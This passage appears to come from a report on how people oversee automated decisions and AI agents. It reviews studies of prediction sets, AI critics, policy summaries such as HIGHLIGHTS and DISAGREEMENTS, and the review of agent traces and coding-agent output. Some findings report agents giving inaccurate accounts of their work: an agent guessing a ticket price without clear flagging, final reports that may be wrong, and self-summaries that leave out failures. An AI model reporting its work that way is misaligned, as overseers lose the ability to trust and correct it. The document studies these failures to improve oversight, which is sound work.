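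Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei's *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) illustrates this with a teacher and a student preparing for an exam. The correct answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student gives a number between −1 and 1 and loses marks equal to the squared distance from the correct answer. Learning costs the student

κ × (distance between beliefs before and after learning)²

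where κ, the Greek letter kappa, is how demanding attention is. The distance is the ordinary geometric one between two lists of probabilities. In this model, the student bothers to distinguish two neighbouring messages only if the difference between the answers they would lead to is at least √κ times the distance between the corresponding beliefs.

Suppose the three answers, true, false and uncertain, are equally common. The teacher can reveal each answer in full or say only whether it is true, without distinguishing false from uncertain. The table gives the average marks lost per question when the student responds in their own best interest.

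| κ | Teacher provides everything | Teacher says only whether the answer is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 1.75 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

When κ is 1 and everything is available, the student learns to tell true from false, because that changes the answer most. The student doesn't learn to recognise uncertain questions, and so answers ⅔ or −⅔ every time. If the teacher says only which answers are true, the student gives this full attention, answers 1 for those and −½ for the rest, and loses a quarter fewer marks than when everything is available.

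The student would still prefer to have all the information. With less of it, the average effort of learning rises from 0.22 to 0.33, which outweighs the better marks. Withholding information therefore helps only by the teacher's standard, which leaves out the student's effort. If the teacher counted that effort, providing all the information would always be best.

The teacher also has to know how much effort attention takes the student, given by κ. A student with a κ of 0.25 would have learned everything, so withholding information only lowers their marks. At 1.75, the student ignores the simplified message altogether and does much worse than with full information. Reviewers also differ in how much effort attention takes them, so a screen designed for a tired reviewer could make an alert one do worse.

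UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* describes a related model in which the sender and the reader want the same outcome. In this model, the sender does best to give a firm recommendation without details in clear-cut cases and full information in intermediate ones. The reader then pays closer attention to the intermediate cases and makes better decisions overall.

These results apply only partly to the review of automated decisions, because the sender in both models has accurate information. An automated system may be wrong, including about which cases are clear-cut. If it shows only a firm recommendation whenever it is confident, the reviewer has nothing to help catch a confident mistake. It is safer to show the most useful evidence first and keep the rest available, although this loses some of the effect because the reviewer can still turn to the less useful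 parts.

### Short lists of candidate answers

A system can also show several possible answers instead of one. A prediction set is a short list designed to contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines conformal prediction, a popular way of making such lists.

The developers first set aside some cases with known answers that they did not use to train the system. They give each case a score for how poorly the correct answer fits the system's prediction, which can simply be one minus the probability the system gave that answer. With 99 such cases and a target of 90%, they use the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. For a new case, the list contains every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off. If new cases come from the same source as the old ones, the list will contain the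 right answer at least 90% of the time on average.

Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions online and has little time for each patient. Without a list of possible conditions from the system, the conditions the doctor considers may depend on which cases they have seen recently. The list directs the doctor's attention to a few plausible conditions, and a longer list can signal that the system is less certain. The list does not show which condition is most likely, so the doctor still needs some way to choose among them.

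The 90% figure is an average over all patients, so the lists can be right less often for some groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have common conditions and 100 have rare ones. The lists could include the right condition for 846 of the first group and only 54 of the second, and still be right for 90% of patients. A doctor who considered only the listed conditions would miss 46 of the 100 rare cases. Developers can set a target for each group, but this requires more data, and they have to choose the groups in advance.

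A list saves the reviewer effort by ruling out answers. Its main risk is that it may rule out the right one, and studying the list more carefully will not reveal the missing answer. A list with a single entry may look like confirmation of the system's decision, although both come from the same predictions.

### Highlights, quotations and critiques

Reviewers can save more time if an explanation directs them to the place where a decision is likely to be wrong. Ordinary text highlights rarely do this, because they usually mark the words that influenced the system, and the fault may be somewhere else. Fok and Weld list studies in which people used highlights to identify fake reviews, toxic comments and fraud. None found that a person working with the AI did better than the person or the AI alone. In a study where people judged whether reviews were positive, highlights helped no more than showing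 the AI's confidence did.

A quotation is more useful when it contains the answer. If a system answers a factual question and quotes the sentence from a trusted source that it relied on, a reviewer can compare the two in seconds. A reviewer can check a refund decision the same way if the system quotes the rule it applied and the date of purchase. But a reviewer who reads only the quotation will miss an exception in the next paragraph, and no quotation can show that the system failed to look at a relevant document.

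In their remaining study, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 31 new participants hard mazes with one of two new explanations that marked the fault itself. The highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall for 16 of them, and continued in blue beyond the wall for the other 15. None of those 15 accepted a wrong suggestion, but they saw only about 45 wrong suggestions in total, so the true acceptance rate might be a few per cent. Still, the result suggests that people rarely follow advice when they can see at a glance that it is wrong.

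Outside an experiment, a system that could detect its own illegal step would normally correct it before giving an answer, so someone or something else has to find the fault. A second AI could read the decision and write a critique, a short statement of what may be wrong and where. The reviewer can then check one claim instead of searching the whole case. A specific critique, such as "The receipt is dated 3 March, which is outside the 30-day limit", takes a moment to confirm. If the critique is as vague as "This refund seems risky", the reviewer still has to do nearly all the work and may be persuaded to reject a good decision.

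A critique can also make reviewers less likely to find the faults it leaves out. An AI critic may overlook the same errors as the AI it critiques if the two had similar training. Reviewers who know that the critic finds many faults have less reason to search when it finds none, and automation bias makes them even less likely to do so.

The checking example shows how this could reduce the number of errors caught. Suppose 1% of 50,000 decisions are wrong and each check takes 0.4 minutes. A second AI, the critic, objects to 5% of good decisions and to either 40% or 70% of bad ones. When it objects to a bad decision, reviewers confirm the fault 90% of the time because they know where to look. Without the critic, they find 60% of errors.

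| | No critic | Critic finds 40% of errors | Critic finds 70% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions worth checking | 50,000 | 2,675 | 2,825 |
| Hours spent on checks | 333 | 18 | 19 |
| Errors caught | 300 | 180 | 315 |
| Errors that get through | 200 | 320 | 185 |

Checking is worth the time only when more than 0.67% of decisions are wrong. Among the decisions that the weaker critic does not flag, the error rate is 0.63%, so a sensible reviewer skips them all. Reviewers then miss all 300 errors in that group, although they would have caught 180 of them without a critic. The weaker critic still saves time overall, even counting the time wasted by the extra errors. With the better critic, reviewers catch slightly more errors than they would without one, in a small fraction of the time, but they miss all 150 errors that it does not flag.

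Reviewers confirm 90% of the real faults that each critic points out, but they catch 36% of all errors with one critic and 63% with the other. An organisation that measured only the confirmation rate would not see this difference.

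## Summaries that show how a system behaves in selected situations

A reviewer who checks decisions one at a time may never learn how the system behaves in general. An operator needs to know this to decide whether to use a system, which of two systems to choose, and when to watch closely. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A policy summary is a small set of situations, or a text, that shows how the agent tends to act.

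People usually can't understand a policy by reading it, because it may consist of millions of numbers in a neural network. Watching the agent takes a long time, and most of what it does is routine. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) divides making a summary into choosing the situations, describing them in terms the viewer understands, and building an interface for exploring them. Researchers have mostly worked on choosing the situations, usually for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward.

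### HIGHLIGHTS

Reinforcement learning often produces an estimate of how much reward the agent will collect if it takes a certain action and then follows its usual policy. This estimate is the action's value, written Q(s, a) for action a in situation s. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, use these values to find the moments when the agent's choice matters most:

importance of s = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

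Their program runs the agent through 50 simulations and calculates the importance of each situation. Once the summary has five clips, a new situation replaces the least important one only if it is more important. Each clip lasts 40 steps, the last ten of which follow the important moment, because a single frame would mean little to a viewer. To keep clips from overlapping, the program waits 50 steps before considering another situation.

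Suppose a delivery robot can carry on, slow down or stop. The table gives invented action values for three situations.

| Situation | Carry on | Slow down | Stop | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty pavement | 20 | 19 | 17 | 3 |
| Person steps into its path | −60 | 5 | 18 | 78 |
| Charging point, battery low | 4 | 3 | 16 | 13 |

If the summary has room for two clips, it will show the person and the charging point. The robot takes the action with the highest value, so the viewer sees it stop both times.

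If the robot had never learned that hitting people is bad, it might value carrying on at 19, slowing down at 18 and stopping at 17 when a person steps out. The importance of that situation would drop from 78 to 2, the lowest of the three situations. The summary would then show the robot charging its battery and travelling along an empty pavement, and leave out the situation in which it would run someone over. Amir and Amir warn that poorly trained agents may not recognise the situations people care about, and suggest combining the values of several agents.

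The formula also depends heavily on the worst action, even if the agent would never take it. A car can swerve into a barrier at almost any moment, so nearly every moment could look important. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) uses a later version of the formula, which takes the gap between the best and second-best actions. With the original values, the robot's three situations would score 1, 13 and 12 under this version.

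The most important situations may also all be alike, so a summary could consist of five clips of people stepping in front of the robot. Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one if the new situation is more important. A less important situation can then stay in the summary because it differs from the others.

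### The Pac-Man experiment

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and then scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Forty people recruited online saw summaries of two agents at a time and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct choice. The summaries came from HIGHLIGHTS, from random clips, or from the first clips of the agent's play.

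The odds of choosing the better agent were about 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the first clips. If people were right 60% of the time with random clips, for example, they would be right about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The first clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early in the game.

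In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than the original version in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents. Participants often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weakest agent. Random clips again did worse than either version.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they compared the two stronger agents in the first experiment, they were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

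*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV for agents that use deep neural networks. People who saw clips chosen by the adapted method were better at comparing Pac-Man agents and describing their strategies than people who saw situations that come up often in play. The researchers also marked the parts of the screen that most influenced each action, but this mostly made no significant difference.

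### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, look for critical states, which are situations where the agent strongly prefers a few actions to all the others. Under one of their two definitions, a state is critical if the entropy of the agent's action probabilities is below a threshold. Entropy, the measure of uncertainty introduced earlier, is low when the agent nearly always picks the same action.

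The other definition compares the best action with the average one:

highest Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > threshold

For the well-trained robot, this gap is 30.3 when a person steps out, 8.3 at the charging point and 1.3 on the empty pavement. Huang and colleagues found this version more reliable. They also rewarded their agents for acting randomly during training, so that an agent would settle on one action only where the choice mattered.

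Many critical states look alike, so the researchers grouped similar ones before choosing which to show viewers. They recorded 10,000 steps of a simulated car's driving, sorted the most critical 10% into ten clusters, and showed the most critical state in each.

The viewer then compares the agent's critical states with their own idea of which states are critical. The agent may treat a trivial state as critical, do the wrong thing in a critical state, or fail to treat a dangerous state as critical. In the robot example, the HIGHLIGHTS summary does not show the last of these faults, but a viewer who expected a clip of the robot stopping for a person could take its absence as a warning.

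Huang and colleagues tested whether people notice these faults in the video game Pong, where a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. They split 72 people into six groups. Five groups saw sets of critical states with at most one kind of fault, and the sixth was told only that the agent won 95% of its games. People trusted the agent much less if they saw it take a wrong action. A missing critical state did not significantly reduce their trust, and there was only weak evidence that it made them more willing to take control. With about 12 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but it gives little reason to rely on viewers to notice what a summary omits.

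In the main study, 60 people judged two driving agents. The better one crashed about once every 700 steps and the worse one about once every 640, and the worse one also failed in some simple traffic situations. People who had seen critical states were more willing to take control from the worse agent than from the better one. People who had watched a minute of driving or a set of random states showed no such difference. However, those who had seen critical states were also less willing to take control of either agent in important situations, which could be dangerous with the worse one.

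### Examples chosen for a particular viewer

What people learn from a summary depends on how they generalise from the examples. Suppose a clip shows a robot turning left towards a charging point. A viewer who infers that the robot's goal is to charge will expect it to turn right when the charging point is on the right, but one who expects it to repeat what it did in similar situations may predict another left turn.

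Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, choose examples by simulating the viewer. For a summary of k examples, they look for the set T that maximises

similarity(policy that viewer model M infers from T, agent's actual policy)

One of the two viewer models uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what the agent is trying to achieve, then works out what it would do next. The other uses a form of imitation learning, predicting that the agent will do what it did in similar cases.

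The researchers made summaries for each kind of viewer and tested each summary on both kinds. An agent moved around a grid of coloured tiles in one task and chose drug treatments for simulated HIV patients in the other. The table shows how often the simulated viewers correctly predicted the agent's actions in situations outside the summary.

| Task | Summary made for a viewer who | Viewer who copies similar cases | Viewer who infers goals |
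|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | copies similar cases | 63% | 20% |
| Grid | infers goals | 24% | 91% |
| HIV | copies similar cases | 89% | 44% |
| HIV | infers goals | 76% | 91% |

Guessing would give 20% on the grid and 25% in the HIV task, so on the grid a summary made for the wrong viewer was almost useless. The researchers picked these summaries for a study with people partly because they showed a clear mismatch, so the gap may not always be so large. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019), by the same researchers, found that some summaries of Pac-Man and HIV agents worked fairly well for both kinds of viewer, though none did on the grid.

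They then asked 147 people to study a summary and predict nine actions. In the HIV task, 78% of participants described comparing new patients with similar ones in the summary. Participants in that task predicted 45% of actions correctly with the summary made for that approach, and 33% with the other. On the grid, where people used a mixture of approaches, the two summaries worked about equally well, at 38% and 37%. The 20 grid participants who described inferring a goal predicted 66% of actions correctly, compared with 27% for the 11 who described copying similar cases.

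A designer therefore has to know how viewers will reason, which can vary from person to person even on the same task. Matching the summary to the viewer helped in the HIV task, but participants still got more than half of their predictions wrong. Some also relied on features the agent did not use. On the grid, for example, some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the researchers had told them it responded only to the colours of the tiles.

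### Where two agents disagree

Summarizing two good agents separately can be a poor way to compare them, because both summaries may show the same important situations, with the agents acting identically in them. Amitai and Amir's program, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for situations where the agents would act differently. One agent, the leader, plays the game, and at each step the program checks what the other would do. When their choices differ, the program lets the second agent continue on its own for a few steps, records where it ends up, then returns it to the leader's path. The agents later swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

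Many disagreements make no difference, as when one car overtakes on the left and another on the right. The program therefore scores each disagreement by its outcome. It converts each agent's values to a scale from 0 to 1, since two agents may use different scales, and adds both agents' values for each final situation:

importance = |combined value of leader's final situation − combined value of other agent's final situation|

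Suppose the badly trained delivery robot leads and the well-trained one follows. When a person steps out, the first carries on and hits them, and the second stops. The bad robot gives hitting the person a value of 0.9 and stopping 0.8, while the good one gives them 0 and 0.9. The totals are 0.9 for hitting the person and 1.7 for stopping, so the disagreement scores 0.8 and has a good chance of appearing in the summary. HIGHLIGHTS left this situation out when it used only the bad robot's values. But if neither robot had learned to stop, they would not disagree, and this summary would not show the danger either.

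Amitai and Amir tested the method with 74 people and three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the others 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries struggled to identify the better agent, apparently because one clip showed the best agent jumping between logs as if it couldn't decide where to go. People who saw the agents' disagreements did significantly better in all three comparisons. They also saw both agents on screen at once, while the HIGHLIGHTS group watched separate videos, so the side-by-side display may explain part of the benefit.

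The advantage of disagreement summaries was less clear when 45 people judged which of two simulated drivers gave more priority to things like speed or keeping its distance. Participants did better with these summaries in one comparison, but mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show one driver only in the bottom lane.

Showing an agent's behaviour in selected situations can also reveal whether an update has made it worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid. After each round, the program switched to a policy that matched the corrections better but was sometimes worse overall. One group watched the old and new policies on the board they had just corrected, and chose the better policy for 42.0% of harmful updates. Another group saw the board on which the policies' scores differed most,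 and was right 72.7% of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen.

The program chose that board using the game's true scoring rule. An organisation with an equally good measure could simply compare the two policies' average scores. Without such a measure, it would have to use a rougher one, and the program might not choose the most revealing situation.

Summarising a team of agents is even harder than summarising one. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) notes that showing each agent's most likely sequence of tasks separately can mislead people, because the most likely combination may be different. For example, two robots might each start most often at the same door, but never both at once. In the paper's 20-person study, participants rated a summary designed for teams as slightly more complete than separate summaries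 of each agent, but not significantly better in other ways.

### Covering the reasons for decisions

Many automated systems make separate decisions, such as whether a claim looks fraudulent, and have no action values to compare. For these systems, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposes choosing cases that together show the main reasons for the system's decisions. A method called LIME first explains each decision. It makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by removing words from a text, runs the system on each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula shows which features mattered most.

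Their selection method, SP-LIME, takes a budget B, the number of explained cases a person is willing to read. If W_ij is the weight of feature j in the explanation of case i, the overall importance of the feature is

I_j = √(|W_1j| + |W_2j| + …)

The coverage of a set of cases V is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them:

c(V) = sum of I_j over all features j that appear in V

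A feature counts only once, so a second case with the same reasons doesn't increase coverage. Finding the best set can take too long when there are many cases, so SP-LIME uses a greedy algorithm. It picks the case with the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds whichever case increases coverage most, until it has B cases. This always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible coverage.

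Suppose a system has flagged four refund claims as suspicious, and every feature in an explanation has a weight of 1.

| Claim | Features in the explanation | Coverage on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amount, account age | 3.15 |
| 2 | Amount, account age, missing receipt | 4.56 |
| 3 | Amount, missing receipt | 3.15 |
| 4 | Postcode | 1.00 |

The amount appears three times, so its importance is √3, or 1.73. Account age and the missing receipt each score 1.41, and the postcode scores 1. With a budget of two claims, the algorithm picks claim 2 first. Claims 1 and 3 would then add nothing, so it picks claim 4 next, and the reviewer learns that the system sometimes flags people because of where they live. Two claims picked at random would include claim 4 only half the time.

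With thousands of claims and dozens of features, the method would probably leave out a reason that affected only one claim in favour of more common ones. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the method also needs an explanation for every case it might choose. Ribeiro and his co-authors needed up to three seconds to explain each case for one kind of system, but about ten minutes for an image recogniser. At that rate, explaining 1,000 images would take roughly a week.

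The researchers tested SP-LIME with two systems that classified online posts as Christian or atheist. The first was right 94.0% of the time on posts from its original source but only 57.3% on other websites, because it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" in the message headers. For the second system, the researchers removed many of these features, and it scored 88.6% on the original source and 69.0% on other websites. Anyone comparing only the scores on the original source would therefore have chosen the wrong system. People recruited online saw six posts, with explanations of how the systems classified them, and chose the system they thought would do better in the real world. When the posts were picked at random, 75% chose correctly, and many more did when SP-LIME picked the posts.

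Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne argue that SP-LIME does not suit agents that act over many steps, because it does not account for the consequences of their decisions. A robot might slow down and stop for the same few reasons all day, but a summary of those reasons would not show which stops prevented an accident.

### Summaries in words

A text summary can state the general pattern that viewers of clips have to work out for themselves. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, a system that uses a language model to write policy summaries. A program first describes in words what the agent could see and what it did at each step, usually for 50 complete runs of a task. GPT-4 Turbo then writes several summaries of this record. If the record is too long, the model summarises parts of it and combines the results. Another program converts the summaries into lists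 of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks one at a moderate distance from the average to balance general points against detail.

Six graduate students with reinforcement learning experience watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the students' points, and the students supported 84% of SySLLM's points, with partial matches counting as half. One unsupported claim was that an agent frequently checked for walls in its path. A reader who has only the text cannot tell which claims are false, whereas a clip shows something the agent actually did.

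In a study of 192 people, 75.5% preferred text summaries written by a language model to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. But when matching a summary to one of three short videos of different agents, participants did not do significantly better with either kind. Those who read the text were more confident about one of the agents. One participant liked that the text explained why an agent made turns that seemed random. The language model had no access to the agent's reasons, however, so any such explanation was a guess based on the agent's behaviour.

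Text summaries can also miss rare failures. An agent that fails in one run out of a hundred has about a 60% chance of completing 50 runs without failing. Even if a failure occurs, the language model may leave it out, because Admoni and colleagues designed the summaries to describe recurring patterns. An AI agent that summarizes its own work can make the same omissions.

### Knowing when to take over

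An operator who can take control of an agent needs to know where it performs badly. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *Trust me on this*, study operators who can interrupt an agent at any step. Each interruption has a cost, c, and the operator then controls the system for a fixed number of steps, h. Taking over is therefore worthwhile when

expected reward if the operator takes over − expected reward if the agent continues > c

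An operator who doesn't know the agent's policy can only guess the second term. Menkes and colleagues propose three ways to score a summary by training a computer model on it and testing how well the model reconstructs the agent's behaviour. The first measures how uncertain the model's estimates of the values of the agent's actions are, and the second measures how far those estimates are from those of a model trained on all the data. The third measures how well the model predicts the agent's actions in new situations, much like Lage's simulated viewer who copies similar cases. A search program combines and replaces clips until it finds a summary with a good score.

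The researchers tested the third score with a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or only braked. The 160 participants each watched a summary of five driving episodes, chosen to have either a high or a low score. They then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. People who saw the high-scoring summary did better and were more likely to recognise the problem with the left lane. But the study did not compare the method with random clips or HIGHLIGHTS, so a simpler method might work as well.

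The score also gives little weight to rare faults. If an agent misbehaved in only one situation in a thousand, a summary could omit the fault and still predict 99.9% of the agent's actions. Here the fault affected a whole lane, so a summary that omitted it would make many wrong predictions.

In an earlier pilot study, participants tried to recognise an agent from its summary. If the summary contained a crash, they tended to pick an agent that crashed, regardless of how fast it drove or how often it changed lanes. Showing an operator an agent's worst moment may therefore make them overlook how it usually behaves.

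### What the user studies measured

Most of the evidence for these summaries comes from studies in which people chose the better of two systems. Making that choice is useful to someone buying a system, but people can do it without understanding either one very well. For example, a single clip of Pac-Man getting caught may be enough to decide. Even the better system may still have a serious fault.

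Predicting an agent's actions is a stricter test, and people did much worse at it in Lage's study. But an average over all predictions can hide errors in the ones that matter. For example, someone scores 90% if they correctly predict what a delivery robot will do on nine stretches of empty pavement but wrongly expect it to stop for a person.

Reviewers and operators most need to find faults. The studies by Huang, Solomon and Menkes come closest to testing whether summaries help with this, and all three found that a well-chosen summary can. Huber and colleagues also cite research in which summaries helped people identify where an agent needed more training. But in the Pong study the researchers put the faults into the summaries themselves, in Solomon's study the program had the true scores, and in Menkes's study the fault affected a quarter of the road. None of them tested a rare fault that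 would not show up in the agent's own values.

The participants were mostly recruited online and watched games or simple simulations. Ofra Amir is an author of most of the studies, so there is little independent replication. Participants' opinions were an unreliable measure of how well summaries worked, since people were often just as confident or satisfied when a summary helped them less.

A better test would give professional reviewers an agent with a known dangerous fault that does not rank as important under the agent's own values, and count how many reviewers find the fault. Researchers could compare summaries based on the agent's values with summaries that select situations in other ways, such as using a list of dangers written by people who know the job or ranking logged actions by how unusual they are.

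## Reading the records and reports of AI agents

Knowing how an agent usually behaves does not tell a reviewer whether it did a particular job properly. For that, the reviewer has to read what the agent left behind. This record, called a trace, usually has five parts:

- Plan: what the agent intends to do.
- Steps: each call to a tool, such as opening a web page, editing a file or running a command.
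- Tool outputs: what each tool returned, such as the text of the page or an error message.
- Commentary: the agent's explanations between steps.
- Final report: the agent's account of what it did and found.

The agent writes the plan, the commentary and the report. The software that runs the agent records its steps and outputs, so this record shows what happened even if the agent's account is wrong. The record is also much longer than the agent's account, and most people start with the report.

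### Reading every step

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in records of AI agents' actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser. The system lists the agent's plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots.

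In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once and could correct it as it worked. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and ten of twelve calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

These figures describe the person and the agent together, so they are not hit rates, but they show that a small error can make the final answer wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Because the family planned four visits, a $5 error in one ticket would change the answer by $20. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

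Participants found the record long and repetitive. Many read only the final answer, or opened the record only if the answer looked odd. This saves time, but readers can miss an estimated ticket price because it can look normal.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display gave a short explanation of the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification display listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would bring no guests. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each display to judge finished jobs and could also open the full record.

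| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 |

Each display came with different jobs, only two of which had wrong answers, so some of the difference may come from the jobs. The specification display also took the longest to use, and some participants felt lost without the order of events.

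People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the job sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". An outline of the process is weak evidence, because it can look the same whether or not the agent carried out each step correctly. For example, "Find the ticket prices, multiply by four, subtract the cost of the passes" is a good method even if the agent guessed one of the prices.

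Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and its process looks reasonable for 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process should raise a reviewer's confidence only from 80% to 82%. It probably reassures reviewers more than that because they compare the process with what they would have done themselves. This comparison can reveal a bad plan, and several participants found errors that way, but it doesn't check whether the agent carried out the plan correctly.

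### A checklist linked to the record

The third study tested an interface that combined the specification display with the full record. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark each one it had left unresolved, and a red cross each one it had contradicted. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with an ordinary Magentic-UI record. Half of the answers were wrong.

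Participants were right 77% of the time with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary record, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that this gain did not come from finding more errors. People identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface, but they wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary record and none with the new interface.

When people found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record, though with so few people the true difference could be zero. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, rating their confidence at 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record. With the new interface, people were also more confident when they missed an error than when they caught one.

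The ticks may be partly responsible, because the researchers based them on the agent's own account. A requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also point out that participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new interface. The agent ran on GPT-5, a 2025 model, so its mistakes may not be typical of newer agents.

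### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can also get evidence by running an agent's code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people find silent defects, which are errors that trigger no warning and pass the visible automatic checks. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python used a coding agent for six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first solution was correct for one task, had a silent defect for another, and failed the visible checks for the third. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

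Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Silent defect present | 71 | 100% |
| Did some check beyond the required one | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
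| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 37% |

Participants fixed the other two defects without following this path. The most common point of failure was choosing a relevant check, as many participants did extra checks but never thought of one that could reveal the defect. In 23 of the failures, they only did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. When participants had evidence that could expose the defect, they recognised it 30 times out of 35.

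Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they didn't, although the first figure includes the time spent on the repair. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

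Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. Of the sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they fixed. But the ratings were useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people used the scale differently.

In this study, two-thirds of the agent's first solutions were wrong. Research on visual search suggests that people miss more errors when errors are rare, so programmers may miss a larger share of silent defects at work if the agent is wrong less often there. On the other hand, the tasks had no real consequences, and one participant admitted trying less hard for that reason.

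### A test that can expose the fault

One task shows why an extra check so often achieved nothing. The program had to add up what each club member owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. It correctly ignored cancelled charges, but it also ignored refunds, which it should have subtracted. Here are three tests a reviewer might run, with invented amounts.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty program |
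|---|---|---|
| Charge of $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Charge of $60 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $60 | $60 |
| Charge of $60 and a refund of $60 | $0 | $60 |

The program passes the first two tests, and running them a hundred times with different amounts would not reveal the error. The test with a cancelled charge looks thorough because it covers a special case from the instructions. Only a test with a refund gives a wrong total, and the reviewer must still realise that it should be zero. Someone who reads the code could also notice that it never subtracts anything.

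This was the easiest of the six defects, and nine of 12 people fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed the hardest, which was in a program that merged overlapping classes in the same room. The defect was that it also merged back-to-back classes, such as one from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11. A reviewer had to test such a pair to discover this.

After the first round, participants learned how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. The rate of extra checks stayed at about 92%, but participants recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. One participant also began to suspect a trap, and while such suspicion is a good reason to look harder in an experiment, it may not last in ordinary work.

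A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive rather than conclusive because the second group had only six people. Participants also fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, which is not much lower than the 50% they fixed immediately afterwards, so the contrast depends mainly on the very poor result of those six people.

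### What developers say they do

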